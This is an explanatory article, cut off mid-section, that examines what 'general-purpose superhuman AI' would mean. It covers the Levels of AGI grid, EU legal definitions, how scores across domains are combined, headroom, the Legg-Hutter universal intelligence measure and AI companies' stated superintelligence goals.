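# General-purpose superhuman AI models: what they would require and whether they are a coherent goal

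## General ability and superhuman ability are different things

A general-purpose superhuman AI model would be a single trained model that could do a very wide range of tasks better than people do. No public model yet fits this description. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind judge current models to be superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

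The phrase "general-purpose superhuman AI" combines two properties. Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can handle, and level is how well it does them compared with people. "Superhuman" describes level, and it has no definite meaning until someone specifies the task, the people and the conditions of the comparison.

Either property can exist without the other. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program for the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in 2016, but it could not play chess or summarise a letter. AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence and does nothing else. The pocket calculator is an older example. As the journalist George Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, it is superhuman but narrow.

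Early chatbots were general but not superhuman. In 2023, ChatGPT would attempt a sonnet, a tax question, a translation or a short program with the same model, but an expert in any of those fields would usually have done better.

People conflate general and superhuman ability partly because of the history of the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article on military technology, and that Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that the term caught on because some researchers felt their field had shrunk to single tasks, such as the chess played by IBM's Deep Blue, and wanted to return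 to its original ambition. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative for everyone else's research. On both accounts, "general" meant the opposite of "narrow" and had little to do with outperforming people.

The meaning of "AGI" has since drifted. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who now use the term mean superintelligence. This does some damage, because people start to treat evidence of general ability as evidence of superhuman ability, and vice versa. For example, they may wrongly take a model's record in mathematics as evidence of breadth, or a chatbot's readiness to attempt anything as evidence of skill.

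### The "Levels of AGI" grid

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, is the usual reference for separating breadth from level of performance. It presents a grid whose rows are levels of performance and whose two columns are "narrow" and "general". "Narrow" means a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The grid's examples date from September 2023.

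| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
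| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none yet; this cell is artificial superintelligence |

(Level 4 was originally "Virtuoso", and older summaries keep that name. Calculators sit in row 0 because they are not AI, however good they are at arithmetic.)

From row 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill. For example, Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the levels in the general column harder to reach than they look. Hardly anyone would rate as Competent across a long list of tasks, since hardly anyone is at once an average translator, an average programmer and an average tax accountant. A Level 5 general system would have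 to outperform the best person at each task, who would be a different person each time.

The rating is also a minimum, not an average. A Competent general system must reach at least the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, and it may do far better on a few of them without moving up a row. Morris and colleagues found the chatbots of 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated them Emerging overall. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) still placed systems of about 2024 in that row.

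Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level. So breadth and level are separate properties, but nobody can measure breadth without first choosing a level. For a set of tasks *T* and a threshold *θ*, the definition amounts to

breadth(*θ*) = the share of tasks in *T* on which the system scores at or above *θ*.

As the threshold *θ* rises, the share of tasks on which a system meets it can only fall or stay the same. The 2023 chatbots were broad at the Emerging threshold and narrow at the Competent one, and the grid lists language models both as Emerging general systems and as Competent narrow ones for "a subset of tasks". On this reading, a general-purpose superhuman model is a system whose breadth stays close to 1 even when *θ* is "better than every human".

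Whether AlphaGo counts as superhuman depends on the exact threshold. Genewein and colleagues call it superhuman in its single domain, while Morris and colleagues put it one level lower, at the 99th percentile. Morris and colleagues say their placement of examples is approximate, so we probably can't learn much about Go from the disagreement. But in casual use, "superhuman" can mean either "better than nearly everyone" or "better than everyone", which are different claims.

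Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks belong in the set *T* or what share of them a general system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high and probably short of 100%. The grid's two columns are also crude, since a model that did all of mathematics and programming and nothing else would fit neither of them well.

### AGI, superintelligence and the EU's "general-purpose" model

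AGI most often means AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ on the exact threshold. Genewein and colleagues set it at the median human on most cognitive tasks, and equate this with the Competent row of the grid. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which covers both breadth and level. OpenAI's charter reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work", and Morris and colleagues place that near Exceptional, two rows above Competent.

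Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI exists. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, Musser reports, the company said that AGI might have arrived or become imminent. Agüera y Arcas thinks it arrived years earlier, with the first language models, because he defines AGI by breadth alone. Morris and colleagues reply that breadth has to come with some level of performance. On their view, a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, is not yet good enough at being general. This seems right if the term is meant to predict what a system can be trusted to do. It is less clearly right as a claim about the word "general", which on its face concerns only breadth.

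Superintelligence requires the highest degree of both generality and ability. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds "in practically every field", from social skills to general wisdom and scientific creativity. He left open whether it would be one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but they do not qualify because they are not intellects and are worse than a single person at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far surpasses humans across virtually all domains. Morris and colleagues use this term for the bottom right cell of their grid, while Genewein and colleagues set the bar higher, at the level of large groups of human experts.

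Under European Union law, an AI model can be general-purpose without being superhuman. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can go into a variety of downstream products. The Act does not define "competently" by a percentile or a comparison with humans. It has a stricter tier for models with "high-impact capabilities", but it defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, not those of people.

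As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that much computing is typical for a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. When the guidelines came out, the trade publication The Stack reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that amount.

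Computing power alone does not qualify a model as general-purpose. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained only to play chess, using ten times the threshold amount of computing power. It falls outside the definition because it does nothing else, and superhuman play would not change that. The Act's category depends almost entirely on breadth, so a mediocre chatbot can belong to it while being worse than a competent adult at everything it does.

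### How developers make a general-purpose model and put it to work

The Act's definition mentions training by "self-supervision at scale", which describes pretraining, the first stage of making a current general-purpose model. Developers gather an enormous amount of text and computer code, often with images, and a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this step over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the next token in the text serves as the correct answer.

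The score for this stage is the pretraining loss. For a text of *N* tokens it is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁ … *xᵢ*₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token *xᵢ*, having seen the tokens before it. Lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, *e* to the power *L*. A loss of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4, which means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among seven or so tokens.

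It is somewhat surprising that training on a task as narrow as next-word prediction produces broad ability. In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas argues that next-word prediction is a special task. To continue a chemistry textbook, a court judgment and a football report equally well, a model needs grammar and considerable knowledge about the world. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, is less impressed and thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the entire internet, but would learn better after reading far less than a person.

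After pretraining, a model can continue documents but does not reliably answer questions or complete tasks. Developers usually train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a test suite for code, a proof checker for proofs, or a second model trained on human ratings for essays. Training then makes the behaviour behind the high-scoring attempts more likely.

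Reinforcement learning matters for superhuman ability because a grader can reward a proof that no human has ever written, whereas there is no obvious reason why a model trained to imitate human text would surpass the best human writers. AlphaGo improved similarly, by playing against versions of itself. But graders that are reliable and easy to run exist for games, code and formal mathematics, and hardly any exist for diplomacy or good taste. This is probably one reason why current models have uneven abilities, far above human level in some domains and below it in others.

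On its own, a trained model only turns input into output. To make it act, developers run it in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a web search or a program to execute. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then generates the next step. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is done. People call such a system an agent, though *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition. OpenAI emphasizes that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. EU law does not define the term either, but the European Commission notes that an agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model.

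Agents can also work in teams. A developer with enough computers can run many identical copies of one model at once, each working on part of the problem, with some checking the work of others. Genewein and colleagues mention tournaments in which agents pit hypotheses against each other to find new uses for existing drugs, and allow that a single ASI might consist of millions of instances.

Tools and teams make it harder to say what is superhuman. A chatbot that passes every chess position to Stockfish, a free chess engine, plays superhuman chess as a system, while the model inside it may play badly. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its inner workings and the parts may be hard to separate. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, much as if being handed a calculator made a person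 more intelligent.

Two questions remain about the phrase "general-purpose superhuman model". The first is which tasks the model must perform, which people it must outperform, and how much help it may get from tools and copies of itself. The second is whether a model that met those requirements would be a sensible goal, or whether the phrase combines two properties that do not belong in a single goal.

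## What a general-purpose superhuman model would have to do

The statement "this model is superhuman across the board" is neither true nor false until someone specifies five things: the tasks, the people the model has to beat, the rule for combining results on different tasks, what counts as one model, and how much room each task leaves for beating the best humans. Changing any of these can change whether the same test results make the statement true.

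*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows this happening with AGI. It uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test, under five families of definition, the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on levels of capability, a psychometric profile, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without data on whether the systems replace workers. One person did all the selecting and scoring, so the individual verdicts are open to dispute, but they differ even though the evidence was the same.

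### Which tasks

Proposed task lists vary widely in size. *A Definition of AGI* uses ten cognitive domains taken from a theory of human intelligence. Burnell and colleagues use their own list of ten faculties, from perception to social cognition. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to excel at virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity.

Whether to include physical work is probably the most consequential choice, because a model without a body can't do jobs like repairing a boiler. The "Levels of AGI" grid avoids the problem by covering only non-physical tasks, whereas "virtually all domains of human activity" seems to include physical work.

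The share of tasks at which a model is superhuman also depends on how finely the list divides them. A model that beats everyone at mathematics but nobody at repairs is superhuman at half the tasks on a list with one entry for each. If the list splits mathematics into nine branches, the same model is superhuman at 90% of the tasks.

A list built from existing tests would over-represent abilities that are easy to grade. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's monitoring of its own thinking). Existing tests can also overstate a model's ability. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) reports that experts average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, while the leading models of the time scored 85–88%. It also notes that models that outperform people on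 academic benchmarks can do worse than people on more realistic tasks.

### Which people, under what conditions

A model could be compared with the median adult, the best expert or an organised group, each working with or without tools. To measure a model against people in general, Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. These adults would have the same instructions, response format and access to tools as the AI system. The model would then receive a percentile for each faculty.

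This design can support the claim "better than most people" but not "better than everyone", because a representative sample is unlikely to include the world's best at anything. Burnell and colleagues mention a stronger test, matching the highest human score in the sample, but point out that it is hard to put error bars on a maximum.

Anyone making the stricter claim has to find strong performers. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid each of them to spend 4–16 hours reading about the field before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, with equal computing power and time and the same AI coding assistant, but no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt became the baseline. This method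 is careful, but the best of two or three specialists may still be well below the best in the world.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests whether language models are reliable on tasks that people find easy. For its human baseline, four people attempted each task with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and with no calculator, web search or copy-paste, to match the conditions for the models. They were right 80.3% of the time on 315 candidate tasks. The paper then dropped every task that fewer than three of the four had solved and kept 136 of the rest, on which human accuracy was 90.8%. This selection is sensible for a test of easy tasks, but it alone raised the human baseline by 10.5 percentage points.

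Published human baselines often lack the details needed to interpret them. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* says that many AI researchers recruit participants who are easy to get, such as graduate students and collaborators.

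*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives a reasonable minimum for reporting a human baseline. Evaluators should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI's. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. The model's score also needs error bars, since Burnell and colleagues warn that a generative system can give very different results when it repeats the same task.

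Even a perfect human baseline only supports claims about the people tested and the conditions they worked under. A model that beats a translator working without a dictionary may not beat one who has a dictionary, a colleague and a week.

### How to combine the results

A hypothetical model is tested in five domains, with the best human's score in each set at 100. It scores 180 in mathematics, 150 in coding, 120 in translation, 101 in forecasting and 40 in physical repair.

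| Rule | Result | Superhuman? |
|---|---|---|
| Better in most domains | 4 of 5 above 100 | yes |
| Plain average | 118.2 | yes |
| Geometric mean | 105.5 | yes |
| Harmonic mean | 90.2 | no |
| Average with half the weight on physical repair | 88.9 | no |
| Weakest domain | 40 | no |

In the weighted version, repair carries half the weight and the other four domains carry an eighth each. The average drops below 100 once repair carries more than about 39% of the weight, so two people who disagree about how much manual work matters can disagree about whether this model is superhuman.

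The means in the table belong to a single family, which *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies to this problem. For *n* domain scores *xᵢ*, the generalised mean is

*Mₚ* = ((1/*n*) Σ *xᵢᵖ*)^(1/*p*).

The exponent *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The plain average (*p* = 1) allows a lot of compensation. If the model's mathematics score rose from 180 to 1,000, its average would reach 282, with repair still at 40. Lower values of *p* penalise uneven profiles more heavily. The geometric mean is the limit at *p* = 0, the harmonic mean has *p* = −1, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the weakest score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* describes that last rule as often too sparse to be practical, since the result changes only when the weakest domain improves.

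Averages also rely on dubious units. It isn't clear what being 80% better than the best mathematician would mean, or why it should offset a given shortfall in plumbing. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) raise the same difficulty in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, asking why 0.75 on one task should be commensurate with 0.75 on another. Rules that consider only who did better on each task don't need a common unit, but they ignore margins. The 101 in forecasting therefore counts for as much as the 180 in mathematics, even though a one-point lead could easily be noise.

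The right rule for combining scores depends on the claim. "Superhuman overall" refers to an average, whose weights have to be justified, while "superhuman at everything" refers to the lowest score. A capability profile, which lists the scores separately, is more informative than either, but it doesn't give a yes-or-no answer to whether a model is superhuman.

### What counts as one model

Strictly speaking, a model is one set of trained parameters, also called weights. The strictest test would give a single copy of the model a question and no tools. A looser test would allow general tools such as a web browser, which seems fair if the people it is compared with can use them too.

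Genewein and colleagues point out that software can be copied perfectly, including its memory, and that copies can share what they learn far faster than people can. This blurs the line between an individual and a group, so they compare a superintelligence with large groups of experts. Comparing ten thousand copies with one expert would mostly measure the size of the computing budget.

On the loosest reading, a bundle of specialists counts as a general-purpose superhuman model. A developer could build a dispatcher that sends chess positions to a chess engine, protein sequences to a structure predictor and everything else to a language model. It would look to users like one very capable system, but it would not be a single trained model. Burnell and colleagues would test any such system as a whole, and they note that the human brain has specialised modules too. If such bundles count, building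 specialists and building a general superhuman system could lead to the same product. Much of the argument between supporters of the two approaches therefore depends on whether bundles count.

It also matters whether the system can learn during the test. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter observe that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. The test needs a limit on time or computing power, because otherwise a system might solve a problem by trying a vast number of possible answers, which Legg and Hutter don't regard as a sign of much intelligence.

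### Headroom

Headroom is the room a task leaves for doing better than the best humans. If *V*\*(μ) is the highest expected score that any possible agent could get on task μ, and *V*ₕ(μ) is what the best humans get, then

headroom(μ) = *V*\*(μ) − *V*ₕ(μ).

Where this is zero, nothing can be superhuman, however intelligent it is.

People can already do some tasks perfectly. An attentive adult can always force a draw at noughts and crosses, so even a perfect machine can only draw against one. Chess also has perfect play in principle, but no human gets near it, so engines had plenty of room to surpass people.

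On other tasks, chance limits how well any player can do. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses the number of heads, winning a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. A child who has noticed this will do as well in the long run as any machine. If the coins are biased, a machine could do better than the child, but only by noticing the bias sooner.

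Much real forecasting probably mixes skill and chance in unknown proportions, which makes the hypothetical model's score of 101 hard to interpret. If the highest achievable score is 102, the model has made half the possible improvement over 100, but if it is 200, the model has made only 1% of it.

A test can also limit how far a system can outscore people. The average person scored 90.8% on the final version of *Humanity's First Exam*, so no system can beat that score by more than about nine percentage points. All four people tested solved 86 of the 136 tasks, and on those a machine could hardly outperform them except by being faster.

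A third group of tasks has no agreed standard of "better". Burnell and colleagues call the quality of creative work "highly subjective and domain specific", especially when the work has entirely new features. A researcher can still choose a standard for poems, such as readers' votes or a panel of critics. Either choice makes the comparison definite, but a poem could win by one standard and lose by the other. A panel also might not recognise work far beyond its members' own ability. This is less of a worry in mathematics, because people or programs can check a proof that they could never have found.

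"Better than every human at every task" is too strong a requirement, because no model can meet it if the list of tasks includes noughts and crosses, which people can already play perfectly. A more workable but still extremely demanding requirement is that the model is never worse than the best humans on any listed task, and is better wherever there is room to improve and an agreed standard for judging performance.

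### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid choosing tasks by hand. Their informal definition is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the environments μ in a very large class.

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that takes the history so far and picks the next action. It could be a program or a person.
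- μ is an environment, which receives actions and returns observations and rewards. The class contains every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. Games, exams and jobs can all take this form.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed universal computer, the reference machine.

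The term 2^(−*K*(μ)) therefore gives simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit description about one billionth. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle when they treat 10 as the correct continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8, even though a polynomial can fit those four numbers and continue with 58.

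Deep Blue scores low on this measure. It gets a high reward at chess, but chess is a complicated environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue does poorly everywhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher, because it picks up simple regularities in many environments.

By construction, no agent has a higher Υ than AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more initial probability, and updates these probabilities as observations arrive. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

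The measure specifies which tasks to include and how to combine the results, without referring to humans. It shows that "more intelligent in general" can have a precise meaning, with a scale that extends well past human level. This supports the goal's coherence. But for several reasons, the measure can't be used to establish that an actual model is superhuman.

No program can compute *K* for every environment, so Υ can only be approximated. Υ is also an average. Genewein and colleagues note that even AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment, so a model could have a higher Υ than any human and still do worse than humans at some tasks. The weights reflect how simple environments are, not what people care about. Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the sum to tasks of "current and future human interest", but a hard restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality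 guarantees, and someone would again have to list the tasks.

Other objections concern the formula's foundations. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that it does not account for how much computation the agent uses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the definition.

The most damaging objection is that the weights can depend heavily on the choice of reference machine. Switching to a different universal computer changes *K* by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two. Because the weights depend exponentially on *K*, a shift of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of a million. Legg and Hutter took the constant bound as reassurance that the choice hardly matters.

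Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the rankings of this measure, which Hutter had helped create, depend on an arbitrary choice of reference machine. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The reference machine can be chosen so that this environment has a very short description and dominates the sum. Doing nothing can then score arbitrarily close to the maximum. By a similar construction, any given version of AIXI scores close to zero on some machine where the best agents score close to one.

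These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say they should count as unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt to find a stable ranking of machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because no such ranking exists. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a partial answer: if some class of machines is especially good for prediction, that class can't allow arbitrary weights.

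*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) takes the more practical approach of using a language model as the reference machine, so "simple" means roughly what is simple to describe given human culture. Solvers must give the next items in a sequence. For example, a solver might see "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro" and have to work out that these are Mediterranean countries in clockwise order. An item's difficulty is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, given the visible items, plus the logarithm of the number of steps needed to run it.

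Because the examiner starts from the rule, a fairly weak model can set and verify problems that are too hard for any current system or person. Across twelve language models, success fell as the difficulty estimate rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The range of certifiable difficulty extended about 190 bits beyond what the strongest model could solve. Examiners can therefore create problems beyond current models' abilities as needed and measure progress on them, at least for finding patterns in sequences. They still have to choose a reference machine, but there is now a reason for the choice.

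### Measuring breadth separately from level

Υ merges breadth and level into one number. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues keep them apart by sorting tasks by difficulty. Let ψ(*h*) be the share of tasks at difficulty *h* that an agent gets right. Its capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*.

The measure of generality is 1/*S*, where *S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²) is the spread and *M* = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*. *M* grows when the agent's successes lie at higher difficulties.

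Two hypothetical agents attempt tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10. The first solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none harder. Its capability is 5, its *M* is 12.5 and its spread is 0, so its generality is infinite. The second solves a random half of the tasks at every difficulty. Its capability is also 5, but its *M* is 25, its spread is 5 and its generality is 0.2. In this sense, an agent is general if it can do everything up to its own level. Failing many easy tasks suggests that an agent's successes come from some speciality, even if nobody has identified it.

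Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured capability and generality on a letter-series test that 48 people and 12 computer programs had taken. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions scored very well on capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series of the kind they were designed for and missed easy series with other patterns.

Under the metric, if two agents both have maximum generality and one is at least as capable as the other, it can solve every task the other can. Comparing a single capability score for each would then be enough to tell whether a model surpassed a person across the board. If either is jagged, someone has to compare them task by task.

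The metric still needs a measure of difficulty, and the results depend on which one the researcher picks. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues scored 419 programs for classifying iris flowers, the correlation between capability and generality was −0.32 under one measure of difficulty and 0.11 under another. Difficulty for humans may also be a poor guide to difficulty for machines, so a model that looks narrow under a human-based measure could look general under a machine-based one.

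### Google DeepMind's specification for superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues give one of the most demanding specifications of a superhuman general system, and it fixes most of the five choices. Their artificial superintelligence must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and cultural artefacts of 2010. It should also be faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more", so it would have at most a year to match hundreds of thousands of person-years of work. It must do this on virtually all tasks, which is close to the minimum rule. Millions of copies may count as one system.

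The date is there because human performance improves as tools improve. People with textbooks and computers can do more than people without them, and people with AI can do more still. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. Restricting the experts to 2010 technology and ten years is meant to rule this out.

Genewein and colleagues also consider defining superintelligence as a system that performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of humans. They decide against this definition, partly because it is even more demanding and partly because people would tend to misread it. Even if humans had no thinking left to contribute, they would still have to be involved for the system to produce results they find worthwhile.

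They grant that a system that only matches human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. It would surpass every individual in breadth without surpassing the best specialist at anything. A claim that "superintelligence" has arrived could therefore refer to this system or to a very different one that outperforms the specialists.

The full specification is reasonably clear, but nobody can run the comparison because it would mean assembling the experts and taking away sixteen years of technology. The closest substitute is probably a famous open problem in mathematics, such as the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which Genewein and colleagues list among recent AI results. Specialists had already worked on that problem for decades without success. Nursing and negotiation have no comparable record of what tens of thousands of coordinated experts tried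 and failed to do.

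## The view that the goal is coherent and within reach

Several leading AI companies say they are working towards AGI or superintelligence, but few of them describe a single model that beats everyone at everything. The most direct statement is from Safe Superintelligence, which says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and considers superintelligence "within reach". Its announcement doesn't define superintelligence, so it is unclear which tasks the system would have to do and which people it would have to beat.

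OpenAI has described its aim in several ways. *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". OpenAI's charter sets a lower bar, since a system could outperform humans at "most economically valuable work" and still be worse at the rest of that work and at everything people do unpaid. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), wants to make "truly general AI" available to as many people as possible, which concerns breadth and access. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) name three goals: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. They add that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want".

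Superintelligence is more prominent in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. In it, OpenAI calls continuing to build smarter AI "imperative" but proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI thinks society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI therefore now aims to build superhuman AI up to a limit that nobody has set yet.

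Google DeepMind's website mentions "ultimately artificial general intelligence" but not superintelligence, and it presents specialist systems for weather, DNA and protein structure alongside its general ones. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told Fortune that the founders' mission was "solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else", and that they wanted to be the first to build AGI.

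Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), a letter from Mark Zuckerberg, promises "personal superintelligence that empowers everyone". According to VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg says developing superintelligence is now in sight*, he was optimistic because Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". "Personal" describes whom the system serves, and a very good personal assistant could still be worse at surgery than the best surgeons.

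Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development on 30 November 2026, partly because models may soon be able to build more powerful successors without human involvement. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. These measures concern the pace of development but don't specify how capable the models should eventually become.

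### The argument from a continuum

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, make the most detailed case for this position. They argue that nothing known rules out superintelligence and that there are several ways to get there, but they don't predict that it will arrive. Someone could accept their argument and still oppose building superintelligence.

The argument starts from Legg and Hutter's measure, which treats intelligence as average performance over all computable tasks. Ability on this measure is a continuum, so the argument doesn't need an exact score at which a system becomes superintelligent, just as no exact population separates a village from a city. It only requires a large gap between AGI, at about the level of the median human, and ASI. No computer can run AIXI, which is at the top of the scale, but some algorithms are guaranteed to approximate it better as they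 get more computing power. These algorithms are impractical because small improvements take enormous amounts of computation, but they suggest that a machine could in principle keep moving up the scale.

Genewein and colleagues also connect this theory to current language models. AIXI combines a predictor with a planner. Good prediction is equivalent to good compression. Storing a token that a model gave probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so a model with a lower pretraining loss could compress the same text into a smaller file. Pretraining on a huge variety of text can therefore be seen as a practical approximation of AIXI's predictor, with reinforcement learning and agent software adding the planning. If so, current methods might reach superintelligence "without fundamental theoretical blockers", though Genewein and colleagues call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

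The next step in the argument is that human ability is not an upper limit on intelligence. Any intelligence faces limits such as the speed of light, the energy that computation requires and the time that physical experiments take. Some problems are also too large for any computer to solve exactly. Even a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, because it could not search the whole game tree. But none of these limits coincides with human ability, and chess engines far surpass people without playing perfectly. This seems right in general, although it doesn't show that every task leaves as much room to improve on human performance as chess does.

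The last step is that digital systems have advantages that grow with computing power:

- Today's language models can take in several books in seconds, and the rates at which AI systems take in information and produce output are rising.
- Faster or more numerous chips let them do more thinking in the same time.
- Their working memory can be far larger than a person's.
- They can move to better hardware.
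- Developers can copy, pause and restart them.
- Copies can share their experience directly, without having to put it into words.

People benefit from better computers too, but they can't copy an expert. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many researchers takes years. Once an AI system can do the work, its owner could start 18 times as many copies within hours by taking computers off other jobs, or within weeks by installing new ones.

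One objection is that slow communication may have made people more intelligent. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people have to compress their knowledge into abstractions because they can exchange so little information. A machine without this constraint may never need to form such abstractions. Models seem to learn many human abstractions from training on human text, but Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether that is enough.

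### How fast computing power is growing

These advantages matter more if computing power keeps growing quickly. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors from roughly the last decade:

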